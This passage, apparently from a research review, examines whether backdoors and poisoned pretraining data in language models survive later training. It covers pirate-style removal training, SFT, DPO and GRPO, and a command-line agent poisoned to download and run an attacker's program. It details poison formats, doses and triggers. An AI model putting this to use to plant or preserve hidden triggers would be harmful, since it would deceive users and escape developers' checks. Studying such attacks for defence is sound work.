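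When the team then trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. This second round of training taught the models nothing about the payload, so the pirate training had only suppressed the backdoor. "Gone" in the table therefore means only that the backdoor was suppressed.

In one version of the test, pirate training changed all the weights, while the training back to normal speech changed only a LoRA. Even this restricted change brought the backdoor back.

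People disagree about whether pirate training counts as a success. One commenter on the replication objected that a treatment hasn't removed a backdoor if the backdoor returns when the model goes back to normal speech. The team agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights but doubted that anything better was possible, since a model that learns to talk like a pirate doesn't forget ordinary English either. The commenter replied that if the original study had reported this result, it wouldn't have changed his mind much about the study's conclusion.

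I think whether suppressing a backdoor is enough depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to deploy the model needs more than suppression, because any customer's fine-tuning might undo it. To test whether a planted behaviour can withstand untargeted training, a researcher only needs to know that the behaviour stops appearing, because a more sophisticated technique tested on the same model might get credit for the same superficial effect.

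*Return in the middle of removal*

In some runs, the backdoor also came back during removal training. The ASR fell sharply or reached zero, then rose again as the model continued to train on the same kind of data. To see how common this was, the team ran ordinary helpful SFT on each of the three 70B models, starting from six points during insertion. The backdoor returned in several of these runs.

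The team couldn't explain why the backdoor returned, and found no way to predict or prevent it. The training loss sometimes jumped when the backdoor began to return, which would suggest unstable training, but often it didn't. The returns weren't limited to high learning rates, though they were much rarer in pirate training.

This finding makes retention harder to measure, because a single measurement at the end of training doesn't show whether backdoor activity stayed low throughout or just happened to be low at that moment. The backdoor's return also shows that extra training doesn't always weaken a backdoor, even when the data stays the same.

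### Learning rate, optimiser and the cost to capability

The learning rate of the later training had a large effect. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training stopped the payload in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps, and the team suspect it would never have worked on some of the models.

If the effect of an update were proportional to the learning rate, as in the first-order approximation for coding agents, a run at a third of the rate would need about three times as many steps. It needed more than ten times as many. The learning rate times the number of steps was less than 0.0096 at the higher rate and more than 0.03 at the lower rate, so the run at the lower rate needed at least three times as much total training by this measure. Large updates evidently have an effect that many small updates don't add up to.

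The team also report using higher learning rates than is normal for models of this size, because this helped remove the backdoors. A developer who fine-tunes a downloaded model at ordinary rates may therefore fail to remove a backdoor that was removed in these experiments. This agrees with the τ-Bench result, where gentle training left the ASR above 90%.

The optimiser used to plant the backdoor also seemed to matter. Adam is the standard choice, while SOAP is a newer optimiser that also takes into account how the gradients of different weights vary together. The two distilled 70B models were trained on the same data, with the same learning rate and for almost exactly the same number of steps, so they give the cleanest comparison in the table. Ordinary helpful SFT mostly stopped the payload in the Adam model but failed on the SOAP model.

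But SOAP gave little or no extra robustness when the team tried it on their later set of backdoors, although the SOAP models did lose less capability during the removal training. So a clean comparison with a visible difference was a poor guide to other backdoors. That is a reason for caution about the distillation result too, which came from a messier comparison.

All of this removal came with some loss of capability, which the team describes somewhat inconsistently. They write in a heading that pirate training works without substantial capability loss, but call the loss "fairly substantial" when discussing the measurements. Part of the drop on IFEval comes from style, because a model that has to repeat a phrase word for word will fail if it repeats the phrase in pirate speech.

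The rest probably comes from copying another model's answers. De la Fuente and Conmy found direct evidence for this in a different setting. They trained a Qwen model on a new behaviour and mixed in the same set of general questions each time, with answers written by either the Qwen model itself or Claude Sonnet. The model scored 71.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, after training with its own answers, and 38.9% after training with Claude Sonnet's. Each score comes from a single run, but the gap is very large.

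The replication team expect that some further training for capability would recover most of the loss without bringing the backdoor back. They didn't test this, and their results give some reason to doubt it, since training the pirate models to talk normally brought the backdoor back.

### Other planted behaviours

In the later experiments, the team also compared two ways of inserting the 15 backdoors, whose payloads included answering in Spanish, mentioning cats and refusing to help. Backdoors planted by full fine-tuning were much more robust than those planted with a LoRA, and the gap narrowed as the LoRA's rank increased. To allow for damage to the model, the team compared how much of the backdoor remained at each level of performance on maths problems.

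Pirate training weakened even the more robust backdoors, reducing their payload rate by about 25% on average before the maths score had fallen by 10%. Robustness depended on the choice of behaviour as well as the insertion method, since some backdoors resisted training even when planted with a LoRA and others were fragile even with full fine-tuning.

De la Fuente and Conmy, by contrast, found that behaviours taught by full fine-tuning and by LoRA survived later training about equally well. Most of their results came from single runs, and the behaviour was a general disposition with no trigger, so the two findings may not conflict. But it remains unclear whether the advantage of full fine-tuning extends beyond backdoors in small Llama models.

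In any such experiment, later training may simply erase whatever the model learned most recently. The replication team tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B on the answers to MMLU and then running pirate training, and the model forgot very little. So later training doesn't always erase what a model learned recently, although memorised answers may be easier to keep than a complicated behaviour.

Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, found a far more fragile behaviour. They used a LoRA to train Llama-3.3-70B to obey encoded instructions hidden in the user's message and to deny doing so. The model initially followed 81.8% of the hidden instructions. After training on 500 ordinary Alpaca examples, it followed about 8%, and the rate did not recover with up to 4,000 examples. The insertion data had already included 430,000 Alpaca examples,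 so the model had been trained on this kind of data before.

When Basani and colleagues trained the model to be honest about its mistakes, it almost stopped following its hidden instructions. Its rate of confessing to them rose from under 1% to 59%, but most of these confessions were to something it hadn't done. A researcher who saw only the higher confession rate could easily have concluded that the honesty training had worked.

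The fragility might have come from the difficulty of decoding the instructions, so they tried a simpler behaviour, in which a model must never say a particular word. After training on 4,000 Alpaca examples, the model said the word on 175 of 200 prompts designed to elicit it. Merging the LoRA into the main weights before the later training didn't help in a smaller model, and neither did changing the LoRA's rank.

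A commenter suggested that Alpaca's answers are very different from what the model would write itself, so learning them requires large changes to the weights. If so, training on the model's own answers might erase less. It may still erase a lot, though. When de la Fuente and Conmy trained a model on its own answers to general questions, the model lost most of a behaviour that SFT had taught it.

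## Poisoned pretraining data in chat models

The backdoors discussed so far were all inserted after pretraining. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran the first test of whether poison in the pretraining data survives the SFT and DPO that turn a model into a chatbot. An attacker can poison a model at this stage without having access to it. Drawing on earlier work, Zhang, Rando and colleagues estimate that an attacker could control up to 0.27% of one widely used training corpus just by editing Wikipedia at the right times.

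They trained models of five sizes from scratch, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, using the design of OLMo, an open model family. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of a full OLMo run. In the main experiments, 0.1% of those tokens (100 million) came from poisoned documents, which were written as conversations and placed at random points in the data. The models then went through SFT and DPO on two public datasets, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

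### Four payloads, three survivors

Each poisoned model got one of four payloads, three of which had a trigger. The fourth, belief manipulation, was meant to change the model's answers for every user, so it isn't a backdoor in the usual sense.

| Payload | Trigger | Measure | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service: reply with gibberish | Yes | Share of replies that a second model finds very improbable | Up to 100% with the trigger, no more than a clean model without it |
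| Context extraction: repeat the prompt | Yes | Share of the prompt leaked, best of up to 10 attempts | Above 1 billion parameters, more than a handwritten attack extracted from clean models |
| Jailbreak: comply with harmful requests | Yes | Share of unsafe replies | No consistent difference from clean models |
| Belief manipulation: favour a product or a false fact | No | How often the model finds the planted answer more likely than the alternative | Consistent shift towards the planted answer |

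Zhang and colleagues then reduced the share of poisoned data for the denial-of-service payload. Results at 0.01% were similar to those at 0.1%. The backdoor still clearly survived at 0.001%, or about a million tokens, but not at 0.0001%. They tested these lower shares only with denial-of-service, the payload that had worked best, so the minimum needed for the others is unknown.

"Survived" here means only that the poisoned model differed measurably from a clean one at the end of training. SFT and DPO could still have removed most of the effect. For most of the payloads, the only pre-SFT results the team published are sample outputs, which aren't enough to measure how much of the effect remained. The denial-of-service result is still convincing, because a final rate near 100% leaves little room for any loss.

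### Why the jailbreak payload might be the exception

The most obvious explanation is that safety training directly opposes this payload. A model that has only been pretrained will often give a harmful answer to a harmful request. If safety training teaches it to refuse harmful requests in general, it can easily come to refuse those that contain the trigger too. In this experiment, the harmful requests in the poison even came from the same public dataset as the safety training.

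The SFT and DPO data do not train against the other payloads as directly. As with ordinary helpful SFT on the Llama backdoors, training can improve the model's normal answers without changing what it does after the trigger.

But the jailbreak payload may also have been weaker from the start. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, point out that harmful text normally follows a harmful request in pretraining data. A model can therefore predict a poisoned jailbreak document fairly well from the request alone, without learning much about the trigger, whereas it can predict a gibberish payload only from the trigger. If this is right, the jailbreak poison never created a strong link between trigger and payload, so safety training had little to remove.

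The models' limited ability could matter too. After safety training, the trigger still drastically changed the jailbreak models' replies, often making them incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their briefly trained models may not have been capable enough to answer an unsafe request coherently. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained OLMo model of that size. Even the published sample from before safety training rambles and only half complies with the request.

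So safety training did not completely remove this backdoor. The model still reacted to the trigger, although the trigger no longer measurably increased unsafe answers. A more capable model trained on the same poisoned data might react by complying with unsafe requests.

Zhang and colleagues contrast their result with Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, where backdoors survived safety training. The two studies differ in payload, dose and model as well as in the stage of insertion, so the contrast is weak evidence about the effect of inserting a backdoor during pretraining. The denial-of-service result shows that pretraining poison can survive SFT and DPO, and poison in command-line agents has also survived both.

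### Training directly against the payload

Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a denial-of-service backdoor in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. In an appendix, they tested whether a different backdoor, which makes the model switch from English to German after the trigger, survives later training.

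This payload is useful because nobody expects a model to change language in the middle of an English text, so the researchers could measure the backdoor during pretraining without waiting for safety training to make it visible. They could also imitate safety training on a small scale, using German questions with English answers. Answering in German stands in for harmful behaviour, which the model learns to avoid even when the user seems to ask for it.

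They applied this training to backdoors from two routes:

| | GPT-3.5 | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, 90 or 180 of them with the trigger | Pretraining resumed from existing checkpoints, with poison added |
| Instruction tuning in between | None | None, or up to 813 steps on Alpaca |
| Corrective examples | Up to 1,000 | 2,000 |
| ASR afterwards | Below 30% after 100 examples, but not zero | Almost zero, with or without instruction tuning |

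The backdoor from pretraining appeared easier to remove than the one from fine-tuning, but this design can't separate the effect of the insertion method from other differences between the experiments. The models are different, the doses of poisoned data aren't comparable, and Pythia had twice as many corrective examples. OpenAI also doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service changes GPT-3.5. Souly and colleagues suspect that it uses something like LoRA, which would confine the backdoor to relatively few weights.

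The experiment does show that well-aimed training can work quickly. The Pythia models needed only 250 corrective steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. In the coding-agent experiments, 3,000 SFT updates at five times that rate left an ASR of 7% to 20%. Measured as learning rate times number of steps, the coding agents received 60 times as much training. This is only a rough comparison between different models and training set-ups, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the content of the data matters a lot.

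In another experiment, Souly and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests after a trigger. They then trained it on harmless instruction data, a less direct way to remove the backdoor. This also brought the attack success rate close to zero, but only after about 100,000 examples.

Some of that drop may reflect damage to the model. In a related run, fine-tuning the same Llama model on just 1,000 unpoisoned examples lowered its score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 95% to 50%. Part of this decline occurred because the model stopped answering with the letter of an option, so it probably lost less knowledge than the score suggests.

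The language experiment has its own measurement problem, because its ASR counts replies in German and the corrective training discourages German of any kind. A model could score zero because it no longer detects the trigger, or because it still does but has become less likely to write German at all. Training it to use German normally again, without the trigger, would help to distinguish these cases. Equivalent training brought the backdoors back in the pirate models. Neither Souly and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report such a test, so all the backdoors they studied might be suppressed rather than removed.

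The corrective training was also unrealistically well targeted, because Souly and colleagues knew the payload and wrote data to counter it. A developer who doesn't know the payload can do this only by luck, or when safety training already targets the payload, as it does with harmful compliance. Souly and colleagues say they haven't assessed whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training. Studies of other insertion methods also differ in how directly their corrective data targets the payload.

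### Does the size of pretraining protect what a model learns there?

Poison in pretraining data could plausibly be especially hard to remove, because pretraining uses far more data than later training. SFT and DPO may change the model only superficially and leave what it learned earlier in place.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, give the most developed version of this argument, although they write about alignment in general and not about backdoors. They treat a language model as a compressor, because a model that predicts a text well can also encode it in fewer bits. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data, and D₃ a small amount of further fine-tuning data. Under their assumptions, as D₃ grows,

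loss of fit to D₂ ≈ (size of D₁ / size of D₂) × loss of fit to D₁

up to a constant factor. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, further fine-tuning should harm the model's fit to the alignment data about 1,000 times as fast. They compare this to two springs in series, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. They call the tendency to return to pretrained behaviour "elasticity".

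Their experiments are consistent with this. They fine-tuned base models, saved three checkpoints, and then trained the checkpoints on one another's answers. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny. They also trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples, followed by a smaller number of unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer but lost their safety faster. The effect grew with model size and the amount of pretraining.

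*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) accepts this account and describes the pretraining data's pull as orders of magnitude stronger than the alignment data's.

Even if all of this is correct, it doesn't imply that pretraining poison is durable. The theorem assumes a model trained on all three datasets together, so the order of training doesn't matter to the proof. The volume of data behind a behaviour protects it, and poison has very little volume. The 250 poisoned documents used to train the 13-billion-parameter model contained about 420,000 of its 260 billion training tokens, or roughly 1 in 620,000. If the poison counts as a separate dataset, the theorem predicts that it should be extremely fragile.

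Training on 2,000 short examples stopped Pythia from switching to German, so being in the pretraining data isn't enough to protect a behaviour. Volume doesn't decide the outcome either, because a denial-of-service backdoor learned from a million tokens survived SFT and DPO. Both results are easier to explain by whether the later data conflicts with the payload.

A more direct comparison in Pythia shows that the amount of later training was a poor guide to its effect. After planting the German backdoor, Souly and colleagues continued ordinary pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens (1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step). The ASR fell only slowly, whereas training on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers brought it almost to zero.

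Different ways of mixing the poison into the data all gave an ASR of about 100%, but the backdoors then faded at different speeds in the clean pretraining runs. In one case, the backdoor that dropped faster at first was the stronger one later. With only three mixtures, Souly and colleagues draw no conclusion about the cause.

*Replies to the argument from size*

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, argue that a pull towards pretraining is an incomplete explanation. When they trained models on misaligned answers and then on benign ones, the misalignment disappeared within a few steps, just as the effects of safety training disappear when a model is trained on unsafe data. Reversal in both directions doesn't by itself refute elasticity, because the model returns to its starting point each time.

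Their theory adds a factor that dataset size leaves out. Let q be the probability of an aligned answer. In the simplest case, one update changes q in proportion to

q(1 − q) × [ −qN₊ + (1 − q)N₋ + D ]

Here N₊ and N₋ measure how narrow the aligned and misaligned answers are (1 if the model always chooses the same token, close to 0 if it spreads its choices widely), and D is the push from the new data. The first two terms in the brackets are the rebound. Suppose q is 0.9 and N₋ is 0.3. If N₊ is 0.8, the rebound is −0.72 + 0.03 = −0.69. If N₊ is 0.3, it is −0.27 + 0.03 = −0.24, so the rebound is almost three times as strong for the narrower behaviour. In the paper's experiments, safety learned from less varied data did disappear faster, even under ordinary Alpaca training. These forces couldn't be measured directly in a large model, so the evidence for the theory is indirect.

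Their other main finding bears on whether training removes a behaviour or only suppresses it. They taught a model a behaviour, reversed it until the model scored about the same as at the start, and then taught it again. Models given more training on the behaviour the first time relearned it faster, even though the models' scores matched before relearning. A pull towards pretraining doesn't explain this trace of the earlier training. The behaviours had no triggers, but a backdoor might leave a similar trace.

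*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) offers better support for the idea that pretraining has lasting effects. The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. For some models, about 1% of the data was synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved either well or badly. The models were asked to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. Before SFT, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for the model trained without synthetic documents. After SFT and DPO, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the two models chose it 9% and 34% of the time.

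The bad examples had a less lasting effect. They raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% at first, but after SFT and DPO the model trained on them chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained without synthetic documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more bad behaviour may have made it easier for later training to target. They also note that their safety data mostly concerned misuse by users, while the scenarios concerned deception and power-seeking by the AI. Post-training therefore included little about the behaviour they measured, which may be why the good examples kept so much of their effect.

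This study also compares early and late insertion within one set of models. One model saw the good examples throughout pretraining and midtraining, while another saw about a tenth as many in a short stretch of extra training at the end. In the base models, the late examples had the larger effect. After SFT and DPO, the early-insertion model chose misaligned actions 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the late-insertion model. This two-point advantage came with ten times as much synthetic data and is based on one training run of each kind.

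## Poisoned pretraining data in command-line agents

A backdoor in an agent can affect the user's machine as well as the model's text, because software runs the agent's commands there. Hu and colleagues found that poisoned pretraining data can plant such a backdoor, and that it can survive all the training needed to build a command-line agent. After that training, their largest agent, given 32 attempts at each prompt, produced the payload on most prompts with one trigger and on about a tenth of prompts with another.

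### Building and testing the agents

The team trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the design of Qwen3, an open model family. Each model was trained on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. In the main experiments, poison made up 0.1% of those tokens, and all later training used clean data. The team repeated every poisoned run in these experiments with three random seeds, so most of the figures below are averages over three models.

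The payload was a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. One trigger, the rare string, consisted of characters that hardly ever occur in normal text, so an attacker would have to place them somewhere the agent will read. The other, the ordinary string, was a type of file path that might already exist on a targeted company's machines, so a user could include it in a request without the attacker doing anything.

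In clean SFT, the models went through about 144,000 examples five times, or roughly 11,000 updates. Zhan and colleagues weakened their coding-agent backdoors using clean SFT with a similar learning rate and less than a third as many updates. About half of the main SFT data taught terminal commands and the rest was general, with some safety examples added. DPO was much lighter, with around 220 updates at a fortieth of the SFT learning rate. GRPO then took ten passes over 200 shell tasks.

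To measure the attack success rate (ASR), Hu and colleagues gave each agent about 1,000 prompts containing the trigger and sampled 32 responses to each. A prompt counted as a success if at least one response contained the payload. They searched the responses for the payload command but did not run it. A second model judged that well over 90% of a sample of these commands would have worked.

### The backdoor appears during fine-tuning

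The table gives the ASR at the end of each stage for the more effective of two kinds of poison.

| Trigger | Model | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6B | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Ordinary string | 1.7B | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| Ordinary string | 4B | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
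| Rare string | 1.7B | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Rare string | 4B | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

In most runs, the ASR is low until SFT has taught the model the chat format. The 4B model with the ordinary string averaged 30.2% after pretraining, but one of its three runs was at 85.0%, while the other two were at 1.3% and about 4%. So at least one model could produce the payload reliably before any training on the chat format, and it isn't clear what was different about that run.

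Retention is meaningless here because the starting values are so low and variable. Over the whole pipeline, the 4B averages give a retention of about 3 with the ordinary string and about 26 with the rare string, even though the rare-string backdoor is much weaker. Retention also depends heavily on the seed. With the ordinary string, all three runs finished within nine points of one another, but retention is between 1.0 and 1.1 for the run that started at 85.0% and around 70 for the run that started at 1.3%.

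A better baseline would use a format the model already knows, for example by measuring the payload's probability at the relevant point in an unseen document of the same type as the poison. SFT made what was left of the backdoor visible, but without such a baseline, nobody can tell how much it removed.

The attack success rate changes by only a few points in the training stages after SFT. This is weak evidence about whether DPO can remove a backdoor, because DPO barely changed the weights. GRPO is a better test because it greatly improved the agents' accuracy at writing shell commands, and it did not weaken the 4B model's ordinary-string backdoor.

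During GRPO, the ASR of the rare-string backdoors fell by about a quarter in the 4B model and by more than 40% in the two smaller ones. These are drops of two or three percentage points in averages that vary a lot between seeds, so they could be noise, but ASR fell in all three models. GRPO had no such effect on the strong fine-tuned backdoors in the τ-Bench and *Kerkoporta* experiments, so reinforcement learning may erode weak backdoors more easily than strong ones.

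### What one success in 32 attempts means

Counting one success in 32 attempts makes a backdoor look much more reliable than it is on any single attempt. If the agent produces the payload for prompt i with probability pᵢ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

P(at least one success in 32) = 1 − (1 − pᵢ)³²

The reported ASR estimates the average of this quantity over all prompts. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) uses the same formula for models that make repeated attempts at problems of varying difficulty.

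If every prompt had the same probability p, the formula could be run backwards:

p = 1 − (1 − ASR)^(1/32)

For the 4B model with the ordinary string, this gives 1 − 0.073^(1/32), or about 7.9% per attempt. With the rare string, it gives 1 − 0.895^(1/32), or about 0.35%.

But prompts differ, so these figures are only lower bounds on the average probability per attempt. As pᵢ increases, the chance of at least one success rises steeply and then levels off, so raising one prompt's probability from 50% to 100% adds almost nothing to the ASR but a lot to the average per attempt. If 92.7% of prompts produce the payload every time and the others never do, the average per attempt is also 92.7%. An ASR of 92.7% is therefore compatible with an average of anywhere from 7.9% to 92.7% per attempt.

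The appendix gives measured single-attempt rates of 50.9% for the ordinary string and 1.8% for the rare string. Both are inside the possible range and five to seven times the lower bound, so prompts must differ considerably in how easily they set off the payload.

A simple model of that variation comes close to the ordinary-string result. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) works out the case where the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average success rate per attempt is then 50%, and the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 1/(k + 1), or 97.0% for 32 attempts. The agent had almost the same average, but 7.3% of its prompts produced no payload in 32 attempts, compared with 3% in the simple model. So a few more prompts are resistant to the backdoor than an even spread would predict. They may not be completely resistant, since the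 true probability can be above zero even when no successes are seen, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out.

In the 4B model, the single-attempt rate with the ordinary string also barely changed between stages. It was 48.7% after SFT, 48.3% after DPO and 50.9% after GRPO. The ASR alone couldn't show this, because an ASR based on 32 attempts can stay near its ceiling while the backdoor weakens badly. If the probability of success on each attempt fell from 50% to 20% on every prompt, for instance, the ASR would still be 99.9%.

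### Controls, and a gap between the two triggers

Hu and colleagues also trained one unpoisoned model of each size in the same way. These models never produced the payload on any triggered prompt, so the behaviour comes from the poison. The poisoned models performed about as well as the clean ones. At 4B, they averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3% for the clean model. After GRPO, they chose the right first word of a shell command 67.2% of the time, against 64.6%. The backdoor results therefore can't be explained by general damage to the model, as they might be for some of the fine-tuned model organisms.

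To measure the false triggering rate, the team gave the poisoned agents the rare-string prompts with the trigger removed or replaced by a neutral identifier. The payload appeared in at most 0.06% of responses. That rate is per attempt, so it isn't comparable with the 10.5% ASR. When counted the same way as the ASR, false triggering occurred on at most 1.0% of prompts. The trigger clearly makes a difference, though a smaller one than you would infer from comparing 0.06% with 10.5%.

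The ordinary-string test has no matching control. The poisoned agents never produced the payload on 300 plain requests for shell commands, but the ordinary-string test used requests for help setting up a system, some of which mention a remote script. Downloading and running a script is a natural response to such requests, and the agents may have learned to use the attacker's script for set-up jobs in general. Running the same requests with an unrelated file path would show how much the trigger contributes.

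This also makes the triggers harder to compare. For the rare-string test, the team deliberately left out requests to download or install anything, so the payload was unrelated to the task. Part of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% could therefore come from how well the payload suits the request, though the ordinary string may still be the better trigger, as Hu and colleagues conclude. The placement of the rare string seems to matter little, since the ASR was 12.5% when the team inserted it at a random point in the request instead of in a block of surrounding text.

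### Stating a rule and demonstrating it

The poison came in two forms. Demonstrations were made-up conversations in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the payload. Declarations were ordinary documents, such as technical notes, that stated that the trigger calls for the payload. Declarations worked far better, as these results for the 4B model after GRPO show.

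| Trigger | Measure | Declarations | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | At least one of 32 attempts | 92.7% | 3.2% |
| Ordinary string | Single attempt | 50.9% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | At least one of 32 attempts | 10.5% | 0.0% |
| Rare string | Single attempt | 1.8% | 0.0% |

This is surprising because the demonstrations look much more like what the agent will encounter in use. Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a response pattern, which later training on clean conversations can easily overwrite, while declarations teach the model a belief about what the situation requires. Later training shows the agent how to use its tools but doesn't contradict that belief, so the agent can act on it even in a format the poison never used.

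The first half of this explanation requires that the demonstrations planted a backdoor for later training to overwrite, but nothing in the results shows that they did. With the ordinary string, the 4B model's ASR was 0.0% after pretraining and rose to 3.3% during SFT. The model may have learned the pattern only within the chat formats used in the poison, none of which matched the agent's own format. Testing the models in those formats before and after SFT would distinguish between the two accounts. The payload should appear before SFT in either case, but it should disappear afterwards if SFT overwrites the pattern and remain if the pattern is tied to the format.

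Poison written as conversations can also be effective. Zhang and colleagues wrote theirs as chats in formats that differed from the final chat format, and their gibberish payload survived SFT and DPO almost completely. A payload that only requires the model to produce gibberish may transfer between formats more easily than an exact command.

#### Is it a belief?

The second half of the explanation is easier to test, because researchers already have ways to check whether a model treats an implanted claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) use three criteria in *Believe It or Not*: the model should apply the claim in related situations, keep to it when challenged, and represent it internally as it represents true statements. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, they found that claims implanted by synthetic document fine-tuning often met all three, except when they contradicted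 basic knowledge of the world. This makes it plausible that the poisoned agents have acquired a belief, but nobody has applied these tests to them.

To test the first criterion, a researcher could ask the agent what a new administrator should expect when working with the kind of path that triggers the backdoor. An agent that believes the rule should mention it, even though the question doesn't call for a command. To test the third, a researcher could train a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to tell true statements from false ones, then check whether it classifies the rule as true.

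Training the agent on documents that state the rule is false would help test whether the payload depends on a belief or is a fixed response pattern. The payload should become rarer in the agent's responses if it depends on a belief, even though the training included no conversations, and should be mostly unaffected if it is a response pattern. Challenging the agent in conversation would be less informative, because a response pattern might survive that just as well as a belief. The experiment would also show whether correcting a false claim in prose can remove a backdoor that clean SFT leaves in place.

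Earlier work gives some reason to doubt that belief is the full explanation. *Tell, don't show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model on examples of refusing medical advice and on statements that the assistant does give advice about certain parts of the body. The statements had a consistent effect that word matching couldn't explain, but it was tiny, equivalent to raising the chance of an answer from 1% to 3%. In a related task, the effect was only slightly larger in a model with 175 billion parameters than in one with 330 million.

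The effect in the command-line agents is much larger and grows steeply with model size. One likely reason is that the demonstrations in Meinke and Evans' experiment contradicted the statements, while nothing in the agents' clean data contradicts the poison. Another is that the poison contains the exact command the agent must produce, next to the trigger, so the agent could succeed by recalling a string it has often seen near the trigger, without believing anything.

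The ordinary-string trigger also works on paths that never appeared in the poisoned data. After SFT, the 4B model's ASR was 92.0% on new paths and 92.2% on familiar ones. But the paths share an element, which the model may have linked to the command. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a fixed string and that behaviour requiring more than recall might survive less well.

Documents can change a model's behaviour even when they contain no string for it to copy. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, a different team at Anthropic) reported preliminary evidence that documents which only discuss a model's tendency to exploit flaws in its scoring can make it do so more or less often. So belief-like effects do occur, but it is unclear how much they contribute here.

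The declarations also came in a wider range of styles than the demonstrations. Slocum and colleagues found that variety among documents is an important reason implanted facts generalise, so some of the declarations' advantage could come from variety rather than from stating the rule. But the gap between 50.9% and 0.1% is far too large to dismiss, and the ranking was the same with both triggers.

### Larger models and smaller doses

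With declarations, the final attack success rate rises with model size for both triggers. The difference is larger on single attempts, where the rate with the ordinary string is 0.7% at 0.6 billion parameters, 10.9% at 1.7 billion and 50.9% at 4 billion. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training.

The results fit equally well with larger models learning the association better in the first place. By the end of SFT, the ordinary-string ASR already ranged from 14.2% in the smallest model to 92.0% in the largest, and it changed little in the later stages. Without a useful baseline, we can't tell what happened during SFT, so the trend could reflect how well the backdoor was planted, how well it survived, or both.

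Variation between seeds adds more uncertainty. With the ordinary string, the final ASR ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across the three 1.7B models and from 0.5% to 30.6% across the 0.6B models. Only the 4B models were close together, between 87.9% and 96.7%. With the rare string, the ranges for all three sizes overlap or nearly overlap.

All three model sizes also trained on the same amount of data. Souly and colleagues criticise this practice in earlier poisoning research because developers normally train larger models on more data. The smallest model trained on about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest on about 25. Keeping the amount of data constant is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of model size, but it doesn't show what happens when clean data and model size grow together.

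A few additional runs come closer to that situation. The team gave each model an amount of data suited to its size and reduced the number of poisoned documents. These are the results with the rare string, each from a single seed:

| Model | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | ASR after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.1% |
| 4B | 100 billion | 2,500 | 1.4% |
| 0.6B | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.6% |
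| 1.7B | 40 billion | 50,000 | 20.8% |
| 4B | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.8% |

With 50,000 poisoned documents, the 1.7B model had a far higher ASR than the 4B model, the reverse of the main trend. Its ASR was also higher than that of any 1.7B model in the main experiment, though those models had around ten times as many poisoned documents. Its corpus contained less clean data than the 4B model's, so the poison was less diluted, but dilution can't explain why its ASR exceeded that of models trained on a higher share of poison. The difference is most likely due to chance variation between runs. If that variation can be this large, single-seed results can't establish how a backdoor's survival depends on model size or dose.

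The claim that the backdoor survives when only 0.0005% of the data is poison is based on the 4B model trained with 2,500 poisoned documents. Its ASR was 1.4%, or 14 prompts out of 1,000, and the payload appeared in about 0.07% of individual responses. The payload never appeared when the model was given the same tasks without the trigger, so a trace of the backdoor probably survived. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded on 8 prompts out of 1,000. Both counts are compatible with the same underlying rate, so they are little evidence that 2,500 documents work better than 50,000.

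This trace also appeared only with the rare string. The ordinary string worked much better at the full dose, but with 2,500 documents its ASR was 0.0% in the 0.6B and 1.7B models. The team didn't test that combination in the 4B model.

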